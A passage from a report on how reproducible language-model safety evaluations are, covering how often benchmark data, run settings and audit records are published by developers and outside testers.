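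| *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) | Papers on language-model safety benchmarks that made their data available | 87% |

The 87% is much higher because it covers the test data, not the answers models gave. A researcher can use that data to run the test again, but not to check an old score.

Basic test settings are often missing too. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and found that 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or maximum answer length. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark with results from both the developer and an outside tester, the developers' entries included none of the basic settings, while the outside testers' entries included 16.6% of them on average. Some settings may appear in documents that the archive didn't capture, so these figures may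 overstate how much developers leave out.

The evidence on system cards is only descriptive. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that the cards often mention outside evaluators without giving much detail about their methods.

At least some safety studies can release their full data. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), a study of how to compare the safety of models without an answer key, published all its raw audit records. These include the transcripts, the judge's verdicts and scores, and the settings for each run, so readers can recalculate every result in the paper.
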